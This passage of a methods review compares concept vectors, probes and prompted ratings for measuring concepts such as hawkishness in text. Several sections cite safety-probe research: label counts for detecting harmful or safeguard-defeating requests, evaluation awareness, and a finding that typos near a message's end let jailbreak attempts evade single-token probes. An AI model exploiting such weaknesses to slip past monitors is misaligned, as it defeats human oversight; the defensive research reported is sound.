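On the ESG sentences, a few hundred labels were enough for useful results. With 100 training labels, the probe matched or beat the accuracy of the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations, and with 250 it did so in eleven. It also reached the accuracy of the first RFM vector, which used 1,000 labels, in seven combinations with 100 labels and in nine with 250. On governance, Llama's probe was 79.5 per cent accurate with 100 labels, 83.5 with 250 and 87.6 with 1,000, so labels beyond the first 250 still improved accuracy.

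The researchers had already used hundreds of labelled sentences besides these 100 to choose the pooling rule and the template. Someone with only 100 labels would have to make those choices in advance or set aside some of the labels for them.

Other concepts need far more labelled texts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes with between 32 and one million labels on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built their texts in pairs that share every word except the ones that decide the label, so a probe can't predict the label by recognising the vocabulary of a topic. For example, the two texts in one pair differ only in whether a person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps, and only one of them is true.

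They measured the error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and found that it falls towards a floor as labels accumulate. For a probe that reads every layer at every token, the curve was close to

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀),

where D is the number of labels and D₀ is the number that takes the probe half-way from guessing to its floor. On true and false statements, D₀ was 8,177 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 243 for the largest. The floor also falls with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, each doubling of the model multiplied it by about 0.86. A larger model therefore needs fewer labels and ends up with a better probe.

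The next table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed with two sizes of Qwen2.5. "Not reached" means a million labels were not enough.

| What the probe had to detect | AUROC 0.85, 7 billion | AUROC 0.85, 72 billion | AUROC 0.90, 7 billion | AUROC 0.90, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | 330 | 36 | 920 | 120 |
| Agreement with a user's false claim | 1,400 | 440 | 3,000 | 780 |
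| A harmful request hidden in data, such as an email | 1,600 | 79 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Content that breaks a stated rule | 11,000 | 2,800 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| A false statement | 16,000 | 790 | Not reached | 2,900 |
| A harmful request inside text meant to defeat safeguards | 61,000 | 1,400 | Not reached | 20,000 |

Differences in vocabulary probably explain the contrast with the ESG results. Wu and Wei also examined 14 public safety datasets and found that word frequencies alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. On seven of these datasets, their all-layer probe reached at least 0.90 with 32 labels. Word frequencies also predicted the labels of environmental sentences, with an AUROC of 0.954. Hawkish and dovish speeches share much of their vocabulary, so a probe for stance may well need more labels than a probe for a topic.

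Before paying for more labels, a researcher can plot the accuracy of probes trained on 50, 100 and 200 labelled texts. Fitting a word-frequency classifier to the same texts shows how much of that accuracy could come from vocabulary alone.

With few labels, a simple probe is usually the better choice. Wu and Wei also tested a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at a single layer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this probe has 3,584 weights, compared with 100,352 for the all-layer probe. On true and false statements, it got halfway to its floor with 99 labels, while the all-layer probe needed 2,132. The last-token probe then improved more slowly, and based on its fitted curve it needs about 3,600 labels to get 90 per cent of the way. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe was better up to about 9,100 labels, more than most social scientists will have,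 and the all-layer probe was better beyond that.

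## Asking the model for a number instead

Every method described so far requires access to a model's activations. A researcher could instead ask the model to rate how hawkish a speech is on a scale from 1 to 9. O'Hagan and Schein (2023) tried this early on for political ideology in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*. They say they began the project to convince a colleague that it was a terrible idea.

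They gave GPT-3.5 a list of the US senators of 2015 to 2017 and asked for a left–right score for each. Some runs produced scores from −5 to 5 and others from −10 to 10, so they standardised the scores within each run. They then averaged the scores over runs that listed the senators in different orders. The averages correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, an established measure based on senators' votes. Much of that correlation comes from separating Democrats from Republicans, but the correlations within the two parties were 0.83 and 0.72.

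Scoring senators by name doesn't involve reading a document, and the model may only have repeated reputations from its training text, so O'Hagan and Schein also had it score 250 tweets per senator. In the version that worked best, the model first judged whether a tweet was ideological and explained its reasoning before giving a score. Senators' average tweet scores correlated at 0.94 with the scores based on their names, though the correlation was again weaker within each party.

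### The case for leaving the activations alone

A researcher can include as much of a concept's definition in the prompt as they like. When O'Hagan and Schein asked for scores from libertarian to authoritarian, a short explanation of the scale made repeated scores for the same politician much more consistent. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, turned the rules for human annotators into prompts. One rule for political ads is that attacks on a candidate's character are generally more negative than attacks on their record. The prompts that define a concept vector can contain such rules too, but the resulting direction may not reflect them.

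Asking for a number also works with closed models, which are often the strongest. If a closed model is better at recognising irony or the coded language of central bankers, its answer could easily be more accurate than a concept vector from a weaker open model. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a layer or work out which end of the scale is which.

Companies update and withdraw closed models, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the scores. But researchers can put the same questions to an open model, where the two approaches are direct alternatives.

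### Better ways to ask

Direct scores tend to pile up on a few numbers, which Licht and colleagues call heaping. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most political ads either a 1 or an 8. Heaping produces many ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate each chatbot response in a pair separately, from 1 to 5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave both responses the same score in about 42 per cent of pairs. The scores also varied between runs, and even the most consistent models repeated their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

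Much of this is avoidable, because the model computes a probability for every possible score before it gives one. A probability-weighted score is the sum of each number on the scale times its probability, divided by the total probability of those numbers. Suppose two speeches get these probabilities for hawkishness, with the remaining 0.1 going to words that aren't scores.

| Speech | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most probable score | Weighted score |
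|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.9 / 0.9 = 6.56 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4.9 / 0.9 = 5.44 |

The direct scores tie, but the weighted scores put speech A well above speech B. The weighted scores are also the same on every run, which removes the random variation that made prompting look unstable in the LLM-Measure study.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted average score with the most probable score on pairs of chatbot responses where people had already picked the better one. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each response separately, using the weighted average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. Asking this model to explain itself first lowered the weighted average's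 accuracy to 72.7 per cent. After writing an explanation, the model puts most of its probability on one number, so averaging adds little.

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, or reveal only the largest ones. A researcher can then ask the same question many times and average the answers. The average approaches the weighted score if the model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

Another option is to ask which of two texts is more hawkish. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a scale by giving each text i a position zᵢ, so that

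P(i beats j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ).

A text one unit above another wins their comparison 73 per cent of the time, and a text two units above wins 88 per cent. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Ideologies of Politicians* applied this method to US senators. Its gun control scale predicted senators' votes and interest groups' ratings better than general ideology did.

Pairwise comparison takes more work. Ten thousand speeches form about 50 million pairs. Even if each speech appears in only 20 comparisons, there are 100,000 pairs to compare. Licht and colleagues gave the model each pair in four versions, because the order and labels of the texts can affect which one a model chooses.

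### A test on political texts

Licht and colleagues compared these methods on three collections of American political texts: 334 survey answers about immigration, 935 campaign ads and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. Earlier researchers had paid people to compare pairs of texts for fear of immigration, negativity and grandstanding (making political statements rather than seeking facts). Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to these choices and used it as the reference. They tested five open models on 100 texts from each collection.

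They also fine-tuned smaller models on the human comparisons. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. The model learns to give a higher number to the text people chose in each comparison, and it can then score new texts one at a time.

The table shows rank correlations with the human scale. The prompted model is Qwen 2.5 72B, and the fine-tuned one is DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

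| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity of ads | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, five examples in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Weighted score, no examples | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Weighted score, five examples | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned on 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned on all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

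Pairwise comparison beat unweighted direct scores, but weighted scores with five examples matched or beat pairwise comparison and were much cheaper. Fine-tuning helped most with grandstanding, perhaps because that concept depends more on the original researcher's definition. The full grandstanding training set had 32,308 pairs, far more than most projects could afford, but fine-tuning on 500 pairs was enough to match the best prompt.

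Experts had also rated the ads directly, and their ratings correlated with the human scale at 0.85, so the weighted scores agreed with the scale at least as well as the experts. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the scale. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of immigration answers that the model and the human scale ordered very differently, and had four people judge them without knowing which order was the model's. A majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the human scale on one. But two of the four judges had co-written the study, and errors in the human scale are most likely to turn up in pairs with such extreme disagreement.

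A model can rank texts well and still give scores far from the human ones. Licht and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the root mean squared error, a typical distance from the human scale. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the ads nearly as well as Qwen 72B (0.89 against 0.91), but its error was 0.29 against Qwen's 0.13. Llama put nearly all the probability on one answer for each ad, so weighting barely changed its scores, which stayed heaped on a few values.

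With five examples, Qwen's pairwise scores had smaller errors than its weighted scores on immigration (0.16 against 0.20) and grandstanding (0.19 against 0.29), even though they ranked the texts less well. This comparison may favour the pairwise method, because its scores and the human reference both come from a Bradley–Terry model.

### Changing the rating scale

Direct scores also depend on the scale given in the prompt. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested 16 scales on news sentences, film reviews and online comments. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without decimals and with or without negative numbers. Five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored political leaning, sentiment and toxicity.

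The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one respect. Switching between two such scales moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average, and moved about 20 per cent of texts into a different third of the range. Adding a detailed rubric to the prompt made almost no difference, and more reasoning helped only slightly.

Some of this movement comes from rounding. If scores are spread evenly over the range, rounding them to the nearest of three values moves them by 0.125 on average. On three-point scales, scores moved by 0.146 between decimals and whole numbers, so rounding could account for most of that shift. On 21-point scales, rounding should move scores by only about 0.01, but they moved by 0.078. Part of that may be random, because at least the three open models sampled at a temperature of 1 and could have given different scores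 even on an unchanged scale. Weighted scores would reduce both problems, but Jo and colleagues did not test them.

The toxicity scores show a more serious problem. On scales with decimals and negative numbers, 47 to 52 per cent of comments scored in the top third, compared with 12 to 22 per cent on scales without negative numbers. The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to comments with no toxicity, but they seem to have given those comments 0 instead. On a scale from −10 to 10, a mildly toxic comment might then get a 4, which converts to 0.7 and counts as extremely toxic.

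Survey respondents make a similar shift. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose from the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, apparently because they read negative numbers as the opposite of the quality rather than its absence. Negative numbers therefore suit a scale from dovish to hawkish better than a scale for toxicity, which has no opposite. Anyone using direct scores should check whether the main results hold on a different scale.

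### What the answer may leave out

The best argument for using activations is that a model asked for a score has to express its judgement in a single token. Habits like a preference for the number 8 affect that token, while the hidden state may still distinguish two texts that both get an 8. But a concept vector can also outperform the model's stated score simply because the researcher wrote a poor prompt.

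Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tested this without labels, which would have favored the activation-based method. They showed a model two texts, asked which was, say, more coherent, and completed the answer once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They then applied PCA to the differences between the two hidden states to find a direction for judging which answer was right, as an earlier truth-finding method had done with "yes" and "no".

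Across six datasets on text quality and common sense, this direction agreed with the correct or human answers better than prompting did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The prompting baselines were good, and included weighted ratings for the text-quality datasets and pairwise questions asked in both orders and averaged. This is evidence that a model's answers can omit information that its activations contain. However, the models date from 2024, and Maiya and colleagues think the gap may narrow as models get better at following instructions. They tested only choices between two texts and left graded scores to future work.

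Girrbach and colleagues tested graded scores. They trained linear probes on pairs of better and worse chatbot responses, then compared the probes with the same models' answers. The table gives average accuracy at picking the better response and average correlation with 1-to-5 ratings by people or GPT-4.

| Method | Phi-4: pairs | Phi-4: ratings | Qwen3 14B: pairs | Qwen3 14B: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
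| Direct score, 1 to 10 | 74% | 0.59 | 74% | 0.53 |
| Weighted score | 80% | 0.59 | 64% | 0.29 |
| Linear probe | 79–80% | 0.46–0.47 | 78% | 0.48 |

With Phi-4, the probe matched the weighted score on pairs but did clearly worse on ratings. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training pushed the probe's outputs towards the two extremes, which would distort the distances between scores more than their order. The result of a third test, ranking 22 responses to the same prompt, fits this explanation. A Phi-4 probe had a rank correlation of 0.43 with GPT-5-Mini's ranking, and the weighted score had 0.42. A ridge probe fitted to graded ratings might do better on ratings.

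With Qwen, the probe seems to recover much that the weighted score misses. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the cause may simply be how Qwen models tokenize numbers. They split numbers into single digits, so a 10 begins with the token "1". If the calculation looks only at the next token, a response that deserves a 10 counts as a 1. Licht and colleagues stopped their scale at 9 to avoid this problem. Qwen's ordinary direct scores, which don't have this problem, correlated with the ratings at 0.53, better than the probe.

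The published comparisons therefore differ a lot in how fairly they treat prompting.

| Comparison | How the model answered | Labels used by the activation method | Labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (LLM-Measure) | One sampled number from 0 to 100 | None, apart from checking the sign | None |
| Hazenoot and colleagues (ESG) | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 1,000 sentences | None |
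| Zou and colleagues (LAT) | Weighted rating on seven steps | A few, to choose the sign and layer | None |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Direct and weighted scores, probability of "yes" | Pairs of responses | None |
| Maiya and colleagues, without labels | Weighted ratings, and pairs in both orders | None for finding the direction | None |

Maiya and colleagues make the fairest comparison, followed by Zou and colleagues, and in both, reading the activations usually works better than prompting. The LLM-Measure study used a weak form of prompting. The ESG study and Girrbach and colleagues used better forms, but only their probes learned from labels. Examples can also improve prompting. In tests by Licht and colleagues, including five in the prompt raised Qwen 7B's correlation on immigration from 0.63 to 0.81.

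### What it takes to measure an amount

A score can measure an amount in three increasingly demanding senses. The first is order, where a more hawkish speech always gets a higher score. Rank correlation and AUROC test for order, which is enough to pick out the most hawkish speeches.

The second is equal spacing, where a one-point difference means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Suppose three speeches have true hawkishness values of 2, 5 and 8 and get scores of 1, 8 and 9. The rank correlation is perfect, but the gap between the first two scores is seven times the gap between the last two, while the true gaps are equal. An ordinary regression on these scores could then give a badly wrong estimate of how bond yields respond to hawkishness. Studies that average scores or compare changes over time also need roughly equal spacing.

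The third is a meaningful zero, which the researcher needs in order to say that one comment is twice as toxic as another. A raw projection has no such zero, and neither does a Bradley–Terry scale, because adding the same number to every position leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A prompt can define zero as the absence of toxicity, but Jo and colleagues found that models' scores don't always follow it.

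There is stronger evidence that prompting ranks texts correctly than that concept vectors do. In addition to the results on political texts, Jo and colleagues found that prompted scores for film reviews had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the average ratings of 20 people. For toxicity the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.38, but those labels measure the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, not how toxic it was. A comment that everyone finds slightly toxic therefore gets the highest possible label.

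It is harder to test whether the model's scores are evenly spaced, because the human scores used for comparison must be evenly spaced too. On a Bradley–Terry scale, equal distances mean equal odds that people pick one text over the other. The scale therefore puts two speeches far apart if everyone agrees which is more hawkish, even when the difference is very slight. With ratings from 1 to 5, raters may not see the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Testing against both kinds of label would show which conclusions depend on the choice of label.

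There is much less evidence on graded scores from activations. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared projections with human ratings of single words only. The ESG study used mixed paragraphs to test the share of relevant sentences, not their strength. Yang and colleagues compared their scores with outcomes such as bond yields. Only Girrbach and colleagues compared scores for whole texts with graded ratings, but they trained their probes only on pairs.

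### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares all the main methods under the same conditions, although the materials to do so exist. Licht and colleagues have released their data and code, and the campaign ads have both pairwise judgements from the public and direct ratings from experts. An experiment could use one open model and go as follows.

1. Set aside several hundred ads for the final test, and draw training sets of 0, 5, 100 and 500 labelled ads from the rest.
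2. Write one definition of negativity, with the same rules for borderline cases, and use it in every prompt.
3. Score the test ads with direct, weighted and pairwise prompts, including labelled examples where they fit.
4. Score the same ads with opposed prompts, a mean difference and a ridge probe. Choose layers, pooling and prompt wording using only the training ads.
5. Use the same training labels to adjust every method's scale, so that a fixed error such as scoring everything too high doesn't decide the result.
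6. Compare order and spacing against both sets of human judgements, with a word-frequency model and a fine-tuned model as further baselines.

The results without labels would test most directly whether activations contain information that the model's answer omits. If opposed prompts beat weighted scores without labels, the extra information must come from the model. If only the ridge probe beats them, and only with 100 or more labels, the advantage could come from the labels, as it could in the ESG study. Adjusting the weighted scores with the same labels would help separate these explanations, because the adjustment can correct the scale but can't add information about individual ads.

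## How far the score depends on prompt, layer and token

The same model, prompt, text and vector always give the same score. But two researchers measuring hawkishness will probably write different prompts, pick different layers and read the activations at different tokens, so their scores could differ.

Changing the prompt, layer or token could change the concept vector's direction, the ranking of the texts, or both. Studies often compare directions, usually by their cosine, but a researcher with ten thousand speeches cares mainly about the ranking. Another concern is whether a small edit to a text, such as a typing error, changes its score.

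### Similar directions and similar rankings

Suppose three speeches have hidden states that differ only in the first coordinate. The last four columns show their dot products with four vectors.

| Speech | Hidden state | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 7 | −1 | 31 | 29 |
| B | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 | 32 | 28 |
| C | (4, 3) | 10 | 5 | 34 | 26 |

Every speech has the same second coordinate, so that coordinate can't affect how a vector ranks the speeches, but it still affects the cosine between two vectors. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0 but rank the speeches identically. The vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98 but rank them in opposite orders.

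Real hidden states have many coordinates of this kind. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), they contained 8,192 numbers but varied along the equivalent of fewer than 100 directions. A better comparison weights the cosine by how much the texts vary:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

where u and v are the two vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This is simply the correlation between the two sets of scores, so a researcher can get it by scoring the same texts with both vectors.

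Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested whether the weighted cosine between a probe and one trained on another dataset predicts how well the first probe works on that dataset. In every group of datasets, layers and models they tried, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine accounted for as little as 6 per cent. The weighted cosine accounted for less (79 per cent) when the comparison vector was a mean difference. A low plain cosine between two prompts' vectors is therefore a warning that the ranking may have changed, but confirming this requires comparing the scores.

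### Changing the prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested prompt dependence most directly, using the concept of evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it with a mean difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Many wordings fit those descriptions, so Noël wrote six of each kind and paired them in all 36 ways, keeping the task texts the same.

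Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for two directions built from different pairs of prompts. Reading the last token instead of averaging over tokens lowered the second figure slightly, to 0.35.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks because each task appears under both prompts, so the task's own effect largely cancels out. Even the direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. In a design like this, adding more texts can't correct for an unusual prompt, and a stability test that varies only the texts won't detect one.

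Noël then used each direction to separate 400 items labelled as testing or ordinary use. A model's score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three combinations that share a test prompt and differ only in the prompt for ordinary use.

| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with log size |
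|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A model serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the first prompt, larger models seem more aware of being tested, but with the last they seem less aware. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation with model size was positive in 21 and negative in 15. The opposite trends reported by two earlier studies both fall within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes from separate halves of the test items correlated at 0.78, so the choice of items explains only part of the disagreement.

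To see what would make the scores more dependable, Noël split their variance by source and calculated

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)),

where k is the number of prompt combinations and n the number of sets of test items. M is the variance between models, W measures how much the differences between models change with the prompt, I does the same for test items, and R is the rest. Reliability was 0.018 with one prompt combination and one set of items. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt combinations would reach the conventional target of 0.80. Noël's figures for another family of models, OLMo-2, give ten.

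The scores also depended on details that researchers rarely report. Noël tried 12 ways of processing the activations, all consistent with the published description of the method. They differed, for example, in which layers they included, whether they dropped blank tokens and how the prompt file stored line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in scores, more than any other single source.

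The study is a limited guide to scoring documents because it rates models, and the 0.018 depends on how little its four small models differ. Ten thousand speeches may differ much more in hawkishness, which would make M larger and the reliability higher. The six wordings on each side also describe quite different situations, and a researcher with a precise definition of "hawkish" might vary the prompts less. The same calculation with documents in place of models would show how far the ranking of speeches depends on the wording.

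Noël's two prompts define the two ends of the scale, so their wording directly affects the vector. The prompt should matter less when the contrast comes from the texts, as with matched stories.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report results that fit this account in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones under several prompt templates. Probes trained with instructions to judge the statement pointed in very similar directions, even when the instructions were worded differently. But for simple facts, a probe trained on bare statements was almost perpendicular to one trained with the question "Is the following correct?" At some layers, the bare-statement probe was also much worse at separating true statements from false ones when the question was present.

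Rewording an instruction is therefore a mild test of how much the score depends on the prompt. Adding or removing the instruction can affect the score far more, because it changes what the model has to do with the text. Hazenoot and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on the ESG task changed most between templates with and without a definition.

Scherbakov and colleagues found that a new prompt format barely moved the vectors for emotional and moral concepts but rotated those for register, such as formality. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that directions for the same concept under different templates were much more alike than directions for different concepts. That is enough to tell concepts apart, but it doesn't show that the templates give consistent measurements,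 because two vectors for hawkishness can both differ clearly from a vector for optimism and still rank speeches differently.

### Choosing the layer

A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts, including formality, urgency and sarcasm, through 29 models. Henry computed each concept's direction at every layer as a mean difference, using about 250 pairs of sentences. Henry then divided the layers into regions around each peak in how well the hidden states separated the two groups of sentences. The directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285.

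Sampling error explains little of the change in the vectors between layers. Directions computed from separate halves of the pairs at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the eight models Henry checked. The check used the peak layers, where a direction is easiest to estimate, so the figure may be lower at the start of a region. The hidden states also change between layers, so the scores may change less than the vectors do. But a researcher should still use each vector only at the layer where it was built.

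In the original version of the study, from May 2026, Henry proposed taking the vector from the layer where the concept's direction has settled instead of the layer where separation peaks. Henry tested this by removing the direction from the hidden states at each layer in turn and measuring how much separation remained at the end of the model. Removal at the settled layer worked better in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69 per cent).

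The settled layer always comes at or after the peak, so it might win only because it is later. The early control that seemed to rule this out removed the direction at two or three layers for the settled method but at only one for the comparison. In an August 2026 revision, Henry matched both the number of layers and their depth. The settled layers then won in 263 of 493 combinations (53 per cent), which is no better than chance. Henry withdrew the claim that settling gives an advantage beyond depth.

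This is a reason to try layers after the peak, but the test measures the effect of removing a direction, not how well the direction scores documents. The two differed widely in Henry's results for Gemma 2 2B. Mean differences from separate halves of the data had cosines of only 0.62 to 0.90, and removing one left the concept just as easy to detect. Yet a probe trained on one half separated the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. The activations contained the information, but 250 pairs were too few to estimate a stable mean difference in that model.

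Labelled texts are a better way to choose the layer if they resemble the documents to be scored. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 on. But from layers 4 to 10, they ranked true and false statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, when the statements were negated, as in "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. A researcher who tested only statements without "not" would have had no reason to choose layer 20 over layer 5.

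The best layer also depends on the task. Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts but only in much later layers for arithmetic, so a layer that works well for one concept may work poorly for another.

### Typing errors and the place of reading

A typing error rarely changes how hawkish a letter is, so it shouldn't change the score much. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested this with probes that detect malicious messages, such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. They trained the probes on activations from a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using messages from 29 public datasets.

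They then added about three small errors to each test message, mostly near its end, such as a mistyped last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. A linear probe that read only the end of the user's message had caught 97.4 per cent of malicious messages at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the errors, it caught 85.4 per cent. Probes that read the full sequence lost at most 0.5 percentage points.

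The choice of token matters because an error has a strong effect on the hidden state, but mostly near the error itself. A mistyped word rotated the hidden state at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15 per cent as large. A probe that reads only one token next to the error therefore gets nearly the full effect, while one that uses the whole message also reads many undisturbed tokens. A nonlinear classifier at the same single position still lost 12.5 points, so the weakness came from where the probe read rather than from its being linear.

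The balance changed when the researchers put an error in every second word. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malicious messages caught, again at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| What the probe reads | A few errors near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, processed separately and averaged | −0.3 | −16.8 |
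| All tokens, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, with the strongest signals selected | −0.5 | −3.9 |

When damaged tokens are everywhere, a plain average includes them at full weight. A probe that learns weights or picks out the strongest signals can rely more on the tokens that are still informative. An error in every second word is far worse than ordinary typing, but a badly scanned newspaper might come close. Such heavy damage also changed the model's replies more often, so some of the loss may reflect poorer understanding of the message.

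The few errors near the end did little harm to the ranking of texts, and the single-position probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The large loss appeared because small shifts pushed the scores of malicious messages below a fixed cut-off. This matters more to a researcher who counts the speeches above a threshold than to one who only ranks them. But malicious and harmless messages are easy to tell apart, and a similar shift could reorder speeches in the middle of a hawkishness scale.

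Adding fixed text after the message is a simple remedy for a probe that reads one token. David and colleagues added a passage of about 30 tokens, retrained the probe, and read the hidden state at the end of the passage. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6, whereas training the original probe on messages with errors reduced it to 3.7. Many prompt templates for concept vectors already place fixed words after the text, which should give some of the same protection, but the score then depends on those words.

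These probe results come from one layer of one model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied a wider range of changes to true and false statements, including typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. Poulis and colleagues cite it as evidence that truth probes are more fragile than earlier researchers had assumed.

No pooling rule is best everywhere. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), using the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains, compared with 0.932 for averaging over the response, 0.885 for taking the maximum and 0.853 for averaging over all tokens. But *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that averaging over the response tokens worked about as well as using the last one on familiar data and held up better on unfamiliar data. Results can also depend on the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language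 Models* (2026), reading the last token worked for five of six models, but for the sixth it was near chance in most layers.

### Choices that depend on one another

Testing one setting at a time can miss such reversals. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* tested 576 combinations of settings for a direction meant to separate correct programs from faulty ones. The settings were the construction method, the prompts for building and testing the direction, the tokens read, the source of the texts used to build it, the test set and the model. Each task was to use the direction to pick a correct program from four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

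On average, the mean difference beat PCA on centred differences on both test sets, but no other preference held on both. The best tokens to read differed between the two sets. With a mean difference and a prompt that didn't mention correctness, averaging over the program's tokens succeeded on 71 to 77 per cent of BigCodeBench tasks, depending on the model, against 48 to 54 per cent for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65 to 75 per cent against 50 to 64. Pooling the two test sets hid almost all of this difference because the opposite effects cancelled.

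Results also depended on how well the prompts used to build and test a direction matched. On BigCodeBench, one direction built from the last token with a prompt about correctness succeeded on 63 to 69 per cent of tasks when the test prompt also mentioned correctness, but on only 37 to 55 per cent when it didn't. LLM-Measure builds its vector with two opposed prompts and scores texts with a merged one. The code results are a reason to test the merged prompt, though they don't show that it is a bad choice.

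Choosing the layer with unsuitable data also hurt results on BigCodeBench. The researchers built some directions from correct programs and copies with a single deliberate bug. On BigCodeBench, these directions separated pairs of this kind with 83 per cent accuracy, but using them to choose among the real candidates gave a correct program only 20 per cent of the time. Choosing the layer with other BigCodeBench candidates raised this to 33 per cent, close to the 37 per cent possible with the best layer. On HumanEval, the same change made almost no difference.

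These results are for code and for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the settings that worked best may not be the best ones for speeches. The results still show that it is risky to copy settings from a study of another concept without checking them.

### Agreement between prompts is not accuracy

Reliability is how well repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well the evidence supports treating them as measures of hawkishness. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, two early-layer truth probes trained on separate halves of the simple statements would probably give nearly identical scores, but both would get the negated statements backwards.

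The same could happen with two prompts. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.958 after rewording LLM-Measure's definitions of information overload, but if the original vector tracked how much a review complains, the reworded one could easily have done so too.

Poor reliability limits validity. Suppose two prompts are equally good, their errors are unrelated, and their scores correlate at r. Then neither set of scores can correlate with true hawkishness at more than √r. This maximum is 0.71 when r = 0.5 and 0.98 when r = 0.958. A high r doesn't guarantee any minimum correlation with hawkishness, so two prompts could agree perfectly and still produce scores unrelated to it.

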